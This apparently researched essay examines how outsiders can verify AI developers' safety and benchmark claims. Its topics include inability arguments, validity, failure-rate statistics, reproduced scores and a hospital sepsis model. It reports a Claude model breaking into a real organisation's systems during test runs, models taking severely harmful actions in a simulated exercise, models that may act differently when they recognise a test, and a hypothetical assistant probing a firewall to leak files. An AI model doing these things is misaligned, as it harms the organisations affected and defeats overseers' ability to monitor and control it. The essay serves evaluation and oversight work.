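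These reasons justify some omissions much better than others. Keeping test questions secret is easy to defend, though a developer can still publish one example with the pathogen's name removed. But it is hard to see how an attacker could use the number of attempts, the score of human experts, or the score that would have worried the company, such as 70%. These are among the details readers most need to judge whether a result supports a conclusion.

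When evidence really is hazardous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent third party and publishing that party's statement about it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a stricter rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. If nobody outside the company may see the evidence, even in confidence, authors could mention the claim as background but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. This seems a sensible rule for buyers too, since they cannot evaluate secret evidence even if the vendor has a good reason to withhold it.

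### Whether the tests happened as described

Even with an excellent report, readers must rely on the developer for the facts. STREAM rates only the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can comply with it even if the tests it describes are badly flawed. Readers should be able to spot the flaws if the description is true. But if the developer reported running each question ten times when it ran each only once, or left out a test that went badly, the report might show no sign of it.

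McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. A reporting standard alone would not have prevented this, because the company could have filled in every field clearly and still given false figures.

*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. These details help readers understand who ran the tests and what they had to gain, and a developer could add them in one paragraph. Readers would then know whom to ask for the transcripts, which are the best evidence that the tests took place as described.

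## What a finite set of tests can establish

Transcripts can confirm that a developer ran its tests as described and that the model failed them. The developer usually wants to conclude something broader, for example that the model could not help an amateur attack a power station. That conclusion depends on several premises besides the test results.

### The premises of an inability argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. Under its definition, a model is unable to do something only if it cannot do it even with every safeguard removed. If the model could do it but filters would stop it, the developer needs a different argument, about the filters.

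One example considers the risk that a model would let someone without technical training find or exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. A developer can't test this on a real power grid, so it uses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require the same skills. If untrained people using the model still do worse than an apprentice on these tasks, the developer concludes that the model doesn't give them enough help to match one.

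A model's failure on proxy tasks shows that it lacks a dangerous ability only if the tasks cover that ability. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) requires that nobody be able to succeed at the dangerous task without also being able to succeed at the proxy. If an attacker could get into the power grid by tricking an employee into revealing a password, a model could fail every exercise in finding software flaws and still be dangerous. Security specialists can look for gaps like this by reading the task list, without any access to the model. They can also give the tasks to experienced intruders. If many of them fail, a model's failure is only weak evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability.

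Evaluators can write proxy tasks only for kinds of attack that someone has already imagined. For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a written procedure for revising the argument.

The testers must also have drawn out the model's best performance. How close they need to get to it depends on the threat. For misuse, they only have to do better than the attackers will. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving the testers an advantage, such as a copy of the model without safety training and the right to train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. If the worry is that the model might cause harm on its own, the testers have to come close to the limit of what it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to show that they have. Anyone with similar access can challenge the claim that the testers drew out the model's best performance by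 getting a higher score from the same model.

Relying on test results also assumes that the system behaved in the test as it would outside. The results alone can't establish this, so someone has to compare them with records of real use. The developer can do this, and a customer can do it for its own deployment, but an outsider needs access to somebody's logs. Black-box tests, which examine only a system's inputs and outputs, can miss hidden behaviours. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of how badly its models would later behave. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* said they worry about models changing their behaviour to pass.

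The easiest premise to check is that the tested version is the deployed one. A customer can compare the version named in the report with the one its own software calls, although this relies on the developer labelling versions honestly. The tested and deployed versions don't have to be identical. If the developer tested a stronger configuration than the one it sells, with better tools and no filters, the product should also fail the tasks that configuration failed. That inference becomes less reliable if the product gains a tool or further training after the test. Models that anyone can download and modify are especially hard cases because the developer can't take them back, as Goemans and colleagues point out.

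Finally, the pass mark must be safely below the level of capability that would be dangerous. Outside specialists can judge this if the developer publishes the mark and the human scores it is based on. In the cyber example, they would ask whether someone with an apprentice's skill could already do serious damage. Goemans and colleagues define their overall limit in words, as "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical level of risk. Society has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and testers have no special authority over that decision.

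The developer may also want the pass mark to give early warning about its next model, so it looks for simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can predict how far ahead of the dangerous ability the simpler ones will appear, and that both could appear in the same model.

Small doubts about each premise add up. Suppose a reviewer thinks each of the five has a 90% chance of being true. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59%. If they are related, it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. If any premise is false, the tests have not ruled out the ability, though the model may still lack it.

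Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list their premises, justify them and submit them to outside experts, and they want development to stop if the justification is inadequate. Goemans and colleagues are more tolerant of weak premises, because even an imperfect argument lets readers see where they disagree. Under either view, a buyer can ask for a list of premises, which takes the vendor little work to write if it has already thought the argument through.

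An argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities is also likely to stop being true. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that models will eventually cross the danger thresholds if they keep improving. A developer would then have to argue that the model will not use its dangerous abilities, or that safeguards will stop it.

### What a score is evidence of

Whether proxy tasks cover the feared ability is a question of validity, which Stanford HAI defines as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores. A benchmark can therefore be valid for one claim and invalid for another. *Validating Claims About AI* focuses on five types of validity. The table applies types that measurement researchers commonly distinguish to the claim that a high score on GPQA, a benchmark of science questions, shows "graduate-level reasoning".

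| Kind of validity | General question | Question about GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the whole subject? | Can science questions alone support a claim about reasoning in general? |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with something people can measure directly? | Do models with higher scores also make fewer mistakes in written solutions to science problems? |
| Construct | Does the score reflect the abstract quality in the claim? | Is the model reasoning, or remembering facts? |
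| External | Would the result hold in other settings? | Would the model do as well without a list of answers to choose from? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Would a laboratory trust the model with decisions that GPQA doesn't test? |

The same questions apply to low scores. Suppose a model does badly on GPQA, and its developer concludes that the model could not help someone make a poison. The benchmark may contain few questions about making chemicals. The model may have known the answers but given them in a format the scoring program rejected. It may also be poor at exam questions but able to find and explain a published procedure when given a search tool. Any of these would undermine the conclusion, even if the developer reported the score accurately.

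*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) says that construct validity has had limited attention in AI evaluation. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a numerical check for external validity. Before using a proxy task to draw conclusions about a dangerous one, researchers would show that the proxy predicts performance on other similar tasks. The suggested standard is an R² above 0.25 on new data, which is a low bar because the proxy could leave nearly three quarters of the variation in performance unexplained. Applying the result to the dangerous task would still be an extrapolation, but the developer would have some evidence for it.

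Developers often compare a new model with an old one, as OpenAI did with o3 and o1. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), using the same procedure on both is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. For example, if only the new model saw the questions during training, giving both models the same test would overstate the new model's capabilities.

### The rule of three

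Even when a test is valid, testers must decide how many runs are enough. Suppose a developer says that its assistant will not send confidential files to outsiders, and the assistant sends none in 300 test runs. Call any run in which it does send one a violation, and let p be the chance of a violation in each run.

The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p. If the runs are independent and p stays the same, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, find the value at which a clean series would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

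(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p. So np is about 3, and:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/300, or 1% (the exact figure is 0.99%). If the true rate were 1% or more, testers would see 300 clean runs in a row less than 5% of the time. The rate may be far below 1%, or even zero, but these runs can't show that. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs.

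Whether 1% is reassuring depends on how much people use the product. An assistant that handles 10,000 requests a day could leak files 20 times a day, a rate of 0.2%, and still have about a 55% chance of passing the test.

The runs must also be independent, and repeated attempts often are not. If five testers make 400 attempts in total to trick the assistant and all of them fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75%. But if each tester had only one idea and repeated it 80 times, and the assistant responded the same way each time, there are only five independent results, and the upper bound is 45%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/n is inaccurate for small n.) Readers can't tell these cases apart if the developer reports only "400 attempts".

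A low average rate of violations is less reassuring when someone is trying to cause one. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Attackers can also learn from each attempt, which random testing doesn't capture.

### Rare behaviour in 141,006 runs

It can take thousands of test runs to see a rare behaviour. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one run in 23,500.

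If every run had that chance of a break-in, the probability of seeing at least one in 1,000 runs would be:

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4%

A tester who did 1,000 runs would therefore miss the behaviour about 96% of the time. The tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The affected runs each lasted at least about 10 hours. At 10 hours each, 70,000 runs would take 80 years one after another, or about a month on 1,000 machines.

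This calculation is only an illustration, because the runs were neither independent nor alike. In four of the six affected runs, the same model attempted the same exercise and attacked the same organisation. The other two involved different models and different exercises. Counting the four as one incident gives three incidents instead of six, which halves the rate and doubles the number of runs needed, to about 141,000. Anthropic later found a seventh affected run, but it was not among the 141,006, so it does not count towards this rate.

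The choice of denominator makes an even bigger difference. In its second search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no further incidents as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. But Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits. In that exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%.

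Anthropic warns against taking these percentages as rates for ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the company does not know how often such conditions arise in practice. The results still suggest that choosing the right situation can matter much more than adding runs. At a rate of 82%, two independent runs would show the behaviour at least once 97% of the time. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real, and it knew to build such a test only after the break-ins.

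### Very low failure rates

Engineers who wrote software for aircraft and reactors faced the same problem decades ago, with much stricter targets. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a system that just met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

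Testing can't show that software meets such a target. In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

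Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what someone should believe after a period without failures. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and there is no other evidence about it, they calculate an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. Someone would need to have already observed a billion hours without failure to have the same confidence in a billion more.

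A good record with earlier products provides only limited assurance about the next one. Under similar assumptions, after n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose last eight models all proved safe could claim a 90% chance that the ninth will be safe too. That figure is probably too high if the ninth is more capable than the others, because the formula does not account for differences between the models.

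Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one set of data on a command and control system, total testing time rose more than sevenfold between the 50th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures less than tripled. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to become confident that it hadn't except to run the software for a long time again. This is a serious problem for AI products that change every few weeks, because a developer that retrains its model can't simply add the failure-free runs from before the retraining to those from after it.

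These results still allow more modest claims. British guidance for nuclear power stations told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic trials without a failure would support that figure. Ashmore (2014) also argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

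Computers have become much faster since 1993, so engineers can simulate far more tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this has moved the limits of what testing can establish, and they deny having ever proposed a fixed limit. But they point out that with more runs, other doubts become more important, such as whether the program that judges the results is reliable. If that program misses one violation in ten, more runs will not correct the error. AI developers have this problem too, since nobody can read 141,006 transcripts closely and an automated search can miss some, as Anthropic's did.

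### Proofs, margins and permissions

Developers can go beyond the limits of testing by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Such a proof covers every possible input. However, Johnson and Butler say in *Design for Validation* that this is practical only if engineers design the system for it. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof may contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real system.

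For an AI assistant, proof is most promising for small conventional parts, such as the program that checks each outgoing message against a list of approved addresses, because an engineer can specify exactly what that program should do. It is much harder to specify "does not help anyone build a weapon", let alone prove that a large language model meets the specification.

Engineers can also allow for what they don't know by adding a safety margin, since a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will almost certainly hold 20. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software rarely works like this, because it tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under a general level of stress. A program that handles a million difficult inputs can therefore still fail on an easy one.

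Safety margins make more sense for a model's abilities, which developers can at least score. A model that solves none of the easy exercises is probably further from being dangerous than one that solves most of the hard ones. But the margin has to allow for better ways of drawing out what the model can do. A new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one set of exercises from 5% to 71%. If the safety limit had been 20%, the first score would have seemed well below it, but the new scaffold would have taken the model far past it.

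The most practical approach is often to reduce how much depends on the model. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems that don't need complex software to be extremely reliable, for example by adding a separate, simple safety mechanism. A company can do this by denying its assistant permission to send files outside the company and also blocking the connection with a firewall.

Adding a firewall can greatly strengthen the assurance. Suppose 300 clean runs have shown that the assistant tries to send files out in at most 1% of runs, and the firewall fails to block one attempt in 10,000. If the firewall's failures are independent of the assistant's attempts, files get out in at most one run in a million. No reasonable number of tests of the assistant alone could have shown a rate that low.

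That independence needs its own evidence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of the same program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain, probably in part because some inputs were hard for all the programmers to handle. AI monitors can also fail alongside the models they check. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

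A capable assistant might also look for gaps in the firewall and try to send files only when it finds one. The two failures would then happen together, and files could get out in as many as one run in 10,000, a hundred times more often than calculated.

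## What happens when someone else repeats the test

Anyone with access to a model can check a developer's score by repeating the test, which can show whether the score depends on who measured it. Some advertised abilities, such as solving hard mathematics problems, looked weaker when outsiders measured them, while some dangerous ones, such as exploiting software flaws, looked stronger.

### Eight scores that held up

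The research institute Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with the published scores for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 GPQA questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
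| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by the standard error of its own score, which was between 2.0 and 3.2 points. A result of about 2 or more would have been statistically significant. None was above 1, so Epoch's scores were consistent with all eight figures. Developers had reported only seven of them. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch used one from another tester that Mistral endorsed.

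This makes gross inflation unlikely on this benchmark, but Epoch's method could not detect differences smaller than roughly 4 to 6 points. The seven self-reported scores average 1.1 points above Epoch's, and six of them are higher. That could be chance, or some developers may have published the best of several runs. Repeating the test also can't reveal whether a model saw the questions in training, because that would raise both scores.

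GPQA Diamond is unusually easy to repeat, since a tester needs only a prompt, the questions and four possible answers to each. Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings on one OpenAI model, gpt-oss, and got averages between 74% and 80%. The test has so few questions that chance could explain the difference. Testers have to make more choices when they test agents, such as which scaffold to use. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

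Outsiders also make mistakes, and these tend to lower the score. When Epoch compared companies that host open models, it found that some cut answers short or returned error messages, which it counted as failures. If an outsider gets a lower score than the developer, the outsider's setup is one of the first things to check.

### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI said that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch compiled. Most rival models scored around 2%. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* (2025). Both scores are now far out of date, since in September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark's hardest tier. But the o3 case is still useful because the gap between the two scores had several possible explanations.

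One possible explanation for the lower score is that the problems had changed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch as saying that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. This can't easily account for the whole gap. A quarter of 180 is 45, so if the larger set still contained all the original problems, a model that could solve those 45 would have scored at least 15.5% on it, even if it failed every new problem.

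According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had also changed o3 between the December demonstration and its release, making it cheaper to run and more useful in general. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used a more powerful scaffold in its own test or given the model more computing time per problem.

Computing time or the scaffold seems the most likely main cause of the gap. OpenAI's December results included both a lower-bound score and the higher score that the company advertised. The lower score matched what Epoch later measured, so under some conditions the December model apparently did no better than the released one.

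A more troubling possibility is that OpenAI had seen the answers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement, so many contributing mathematicians had not known. Fortune (2025) called this "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

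Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but according to The Decoder he added that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set. The 10% result is weak evidence that o3 had not memorised the solutions, because Epoch's 290 problems probably included most of those whose solutions OpenAI held, and a model trained on those solutions should have done much better. OpenAI's ownership was a conflict of interest that it should have disclosed earlier, but there is no good evidence that this conflict caused the gap.

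### Two scores from the same tester

Even a single tester can get very different scores from the same model by changing the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions. The score measures how efficiently the model plays compared with people, so 60% doesn't mean that the model solved 60% of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

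ARC Prize, the foundation that created the benchmark, designed the first scaffold to be minimal and the same for every developer's model. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The second scaffold uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so they fit in the model's working memory. With this scaffold, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", 34 points above its best score with the minimal scaffold. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

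OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the minimal scaffold threw away the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also discarded the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Turning on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the explanation. The effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a scaffold built by Nvidia.

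Both of Astra's scores are correct, and which one to use depends on the decision. The score from the minimal scaffold is better for comparing models from different developers. The 99.9% is more relevant to a company that will use Astra with OpenAI's own features, although neither score is strong evidence of how Astra would do on work that doesn't resemble puzzle games. The higher score also matters more for a claim that a model can't do something, because an attacker can choose the scaffold too.

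Several outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the minimal scaffold. A fair comparison uses Astra's score on that same scaffold, 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's.

### Good scores on chosen tests

Developers also decide which tests to report. In April 2026 CAISI, the centre within NIST that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In DeepSeek's own results, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

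CAISI first repeated DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond test to check that its own setup was sound, and it reproduced the published result. DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on that test and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites programs in another language, where DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a partly private set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 63%. CAISI did not accuse DeepSeek of reporting false scores.

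DeepSeek may have trained its model on material that resembles the public tests, or the private tests may measure skills in which the model is weak. CAISI's results don't show which explanation is right. CAISI is an American agency comparing a Chinese product with American ones, so its choice of tests also deserves scrutiny. It had at least committed to its tests in advance, which prevented it from picking only those that DeepSeek V4 failed. Outsiders can't repeat a private test, so anyone who relies on the PortBench score has to trust CAISI.

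The same thing happened in July with another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Its developer, Z.ai, called it the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and placed its coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the strongest open model for coding, but that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

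Z.ai published no results on cyberattacks or on GLM-5.2's safeguards. CAISI found that the model was about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, and that it refused none of ten exercises in building a working attack on a web browser's code. A customer who read only Z.ai's figures would have overestimated the model's programming ability and learned nothing about its ability to attack software.

### Dangerous abilities that look larger

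Testers can also report a low score for a dangerous ability because they made the test too hard. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman gives the example of the CyberSecEval 2 exercises, on which the Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 100%. Meta had written the tests and run them on OpenAI's model, so this was not a developer playing down the dangers of its own product.

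Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, developed Naptime. Meta had given each model the full code of a small program and required it to reply with only an answer, leaving no room to reason. Glazunov and Brand first repeated this procedure, then tried Naptime, which let the model think at length, browse the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger.

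| Procedure | GPT-4 Turbo's average score |
|---|---|
| Meta's published result | 5% |
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 2% |
| Meta's prompt, best of 20 attempts | 20% |
| Naptime, one attempt | 71% |
| Naptime, best of 10 attempts | 100% |

These averages include partial credit. Every success with Meta's prompt was a partial solution worth half marks, so repeating this poor procedure 20 times raised the score without producing a single complete solution. Most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason. Prompt wording also mattered. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling a smaller Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to find a flaw and exploit it, its score over 20 attempts rose from 26% to 72%.

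Outsiders can also overstate a dangerous ability. GPT-4 Turbo's score on a second set of tests rose from 16% to 76%, but part of that rise came from changes to the test. A more sensitive crash detector had raised the score for one attempt from 16% to 32% before Naptime was used. Some exercises also had an easy, unintended solution, and the top score fell to 55% once Glazunov and Brand removed it.

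Meta's low scores mostly reflected how it ran the tests, so they were poor evidence for its conclusion that the models it tested were unlikely, as they stood, to disrupt cyberattack and defence. The conclusion may well have been true, and Glazunov and Brand also thought that models needed substantial progress before they could make much difference to security researchers' daily work.

Anthropic and METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, both ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 and METR got 0.51. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 when Anthropic tested it, so the difference between testers was ten times the difference between models. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. There may be a good reason why the two testers' scores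 differed, but Stein-Perlman complains that Anthropic should have explained it.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to give its models ten attempts at such tasks and count a single success as a pass, because a model that succeeds a tenth of the time can probably be improved easily. If the attempts are independent, that model has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The score for one attempt is the relevant one for a customer who needs the right answer the first time, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a model cannot do something, since an attacker can keep trying.

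### A hospital warning system

Hospitals had a similar experience with a much simpler model. Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, sells a program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) reports a claimed accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the program gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

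Hundreds of hospitals were using the program in 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's records and got 0.63. Nobody had published an independent check before then, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Tech Brew (2021) reported that the program was right 63% of the time, not 76%, which misreads the measure but correctly conveys that the score was lower.

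According to NHLBI, the American government's institute for heart, lung and blood research, 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays involved sepsis, and the program missed 1,709 of those, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 18% of patients. On those figures, only about one alert in eight was for someone who had sepsis.

Epic criticised the study. Epic had used treatment records to define sepsis, while the Michigan team had used official diagnostic criteria. But Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* describes a later Michigan study that found a more serious problem. The program scored 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay and 62% when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It scored 53% before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, which is close to guessing if these are also AUC figures.

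The researchers thought Epic's program might partly be picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor. Epic may have measured its own accuracy figure correctly, but much of that accuracy could have come from predictions made too late to serve as an early warning. Hospitals needed to know when the predictions were made as well as how accurate they were.

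Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes an independent study at another health system, MetroHealth, which found that the program benefited patients. Both studies could be right, since an alert that ranks patients poorly may still speed up treatment in a busy emergency department.

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses an international definition of sepsis and can be trained on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. They found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with Epic's 0.83 to 0.86. The developer's figure held up this time, and it is more convincing because one of its earlier critics led the test.

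Hospitals still can't simply adopt the average figure. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alarm at a risk score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. Even then, only 13% to 26% of the patients the program flagged had sepsis. The old version also stayed in use after the published refutation. Epic said in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, that more than 100 organisations were still running it.

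### Misreporting or a missing configuration

When an outsider gets a different score, it is good evidence of misreporting only if the outsider used the configuration that the developer described. For o3 this was impossible, because OpenAI released a different version from the one it had demonstrated. METR disagreed with Anthropic, and Project Zero with Meta, because they set up their tests differently. Outsiders could reproduce DeepSeek's scores, but those scores were a flattering selection. None of these cases shows that a developer made up a number.

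In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had published scores from an internal version of Llama 4 under the public model's name. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. If Meta did publish the internal version's scores that way, it misreported them, because readers would assume that they described the model they could download. Chance could explain the difference between Llama 4 Maverick's published GPQA Diamond score and the one Epoch measured, but that doesn't show that Meta's other published scores were accurate.

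OpenAI's launch figures for Astra are harder to judge because several scores changed within hours, as Forlini found by comparing archived copies of the announcement. Astra's hallucination rate, meaning how often it states falsehoods as fact, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A cyber score for the older Sol rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, with the new figure based on a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The mathematics score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Not every change favoured OpenAI, as two Anthropic models' scores rose on a medical test.

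OpenAI explained that most scores vary by a few points with the version, scaffold and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. One change, however, looks like a choice among runs. A draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum reasoning effort. The published post gave 99.99%, close to the 99.9% that ARC Prize got at a lower effort. OpenAI disclosed in its announcement that it reports the highest score at any effort, but picking the best of several runs tends to favour lucky ones.

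For the hallucination rate, by contrast, readers can't tell whether noise could explain the change. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. If there were 100, the change would be from about four errors to two, which would mean very little. If there were 1,000, it would be from 42 to 20, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. An engineer at the data company Snorkel AI said such late changes are common and suggested that companies say what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

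An outsider who gets a different score can first run a simple public test for which the developer has also reported a score, as CAISI did. If those scores match, the outsider's copy of the model is probably working, and the outsider can then ask the developer which version, scaffold, computing budget and number of attempts produced the disputed score. If the developer supplies these details and repeated runs still score well below the published figure, that figure is probably wrong, through error or deceit. If the developer refuses, outsiders can't tell whether the figure is right, and a buyer would do better to plan around the score that outsiders got from the version on sale.

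## Testing the claim that a system has no agency

An outsider can rerun a benchmark and compare scores, but there is no standard score for the claim that an AI system "has no agency". The claim may mean any of four things, and testers can check only some of them.

Some developers who say a system has no agency mean that it has no consciousness or will. There is no agreed test for this, and a security team doesn't need one, because a computer worm can spread from machine to machine without a will. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) leaves consciousness out of its account of agency. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) points out that a robot can find its way around a room without having humanlike beliefs about it.

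Some developers who say a system has no agency mean that it has no goals of its own. Researchers can measure how fully a system pursues a goal that someone gave it. It is much harder to show that the system has no other goal, because a system with another goal might behave well for as long as doing so served that goal. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) calls success in behavioural tests an increasingly weak signal that a system's goals are the intended ones.

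"No agency" can also mean that the system only talks and cannot take actions. This is a claim about what the system's setup allows it to do, and anyone who can see its tools and permissions can check it.

The claim that a system has no agency can also mean that it does nothing beyond its instructions, which is a claim about propensity. To test this, testers first have to decide what the instructions allow. They can then give the system tasks and check the logs for steps nobody asked for.

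### The dispute of July 2026

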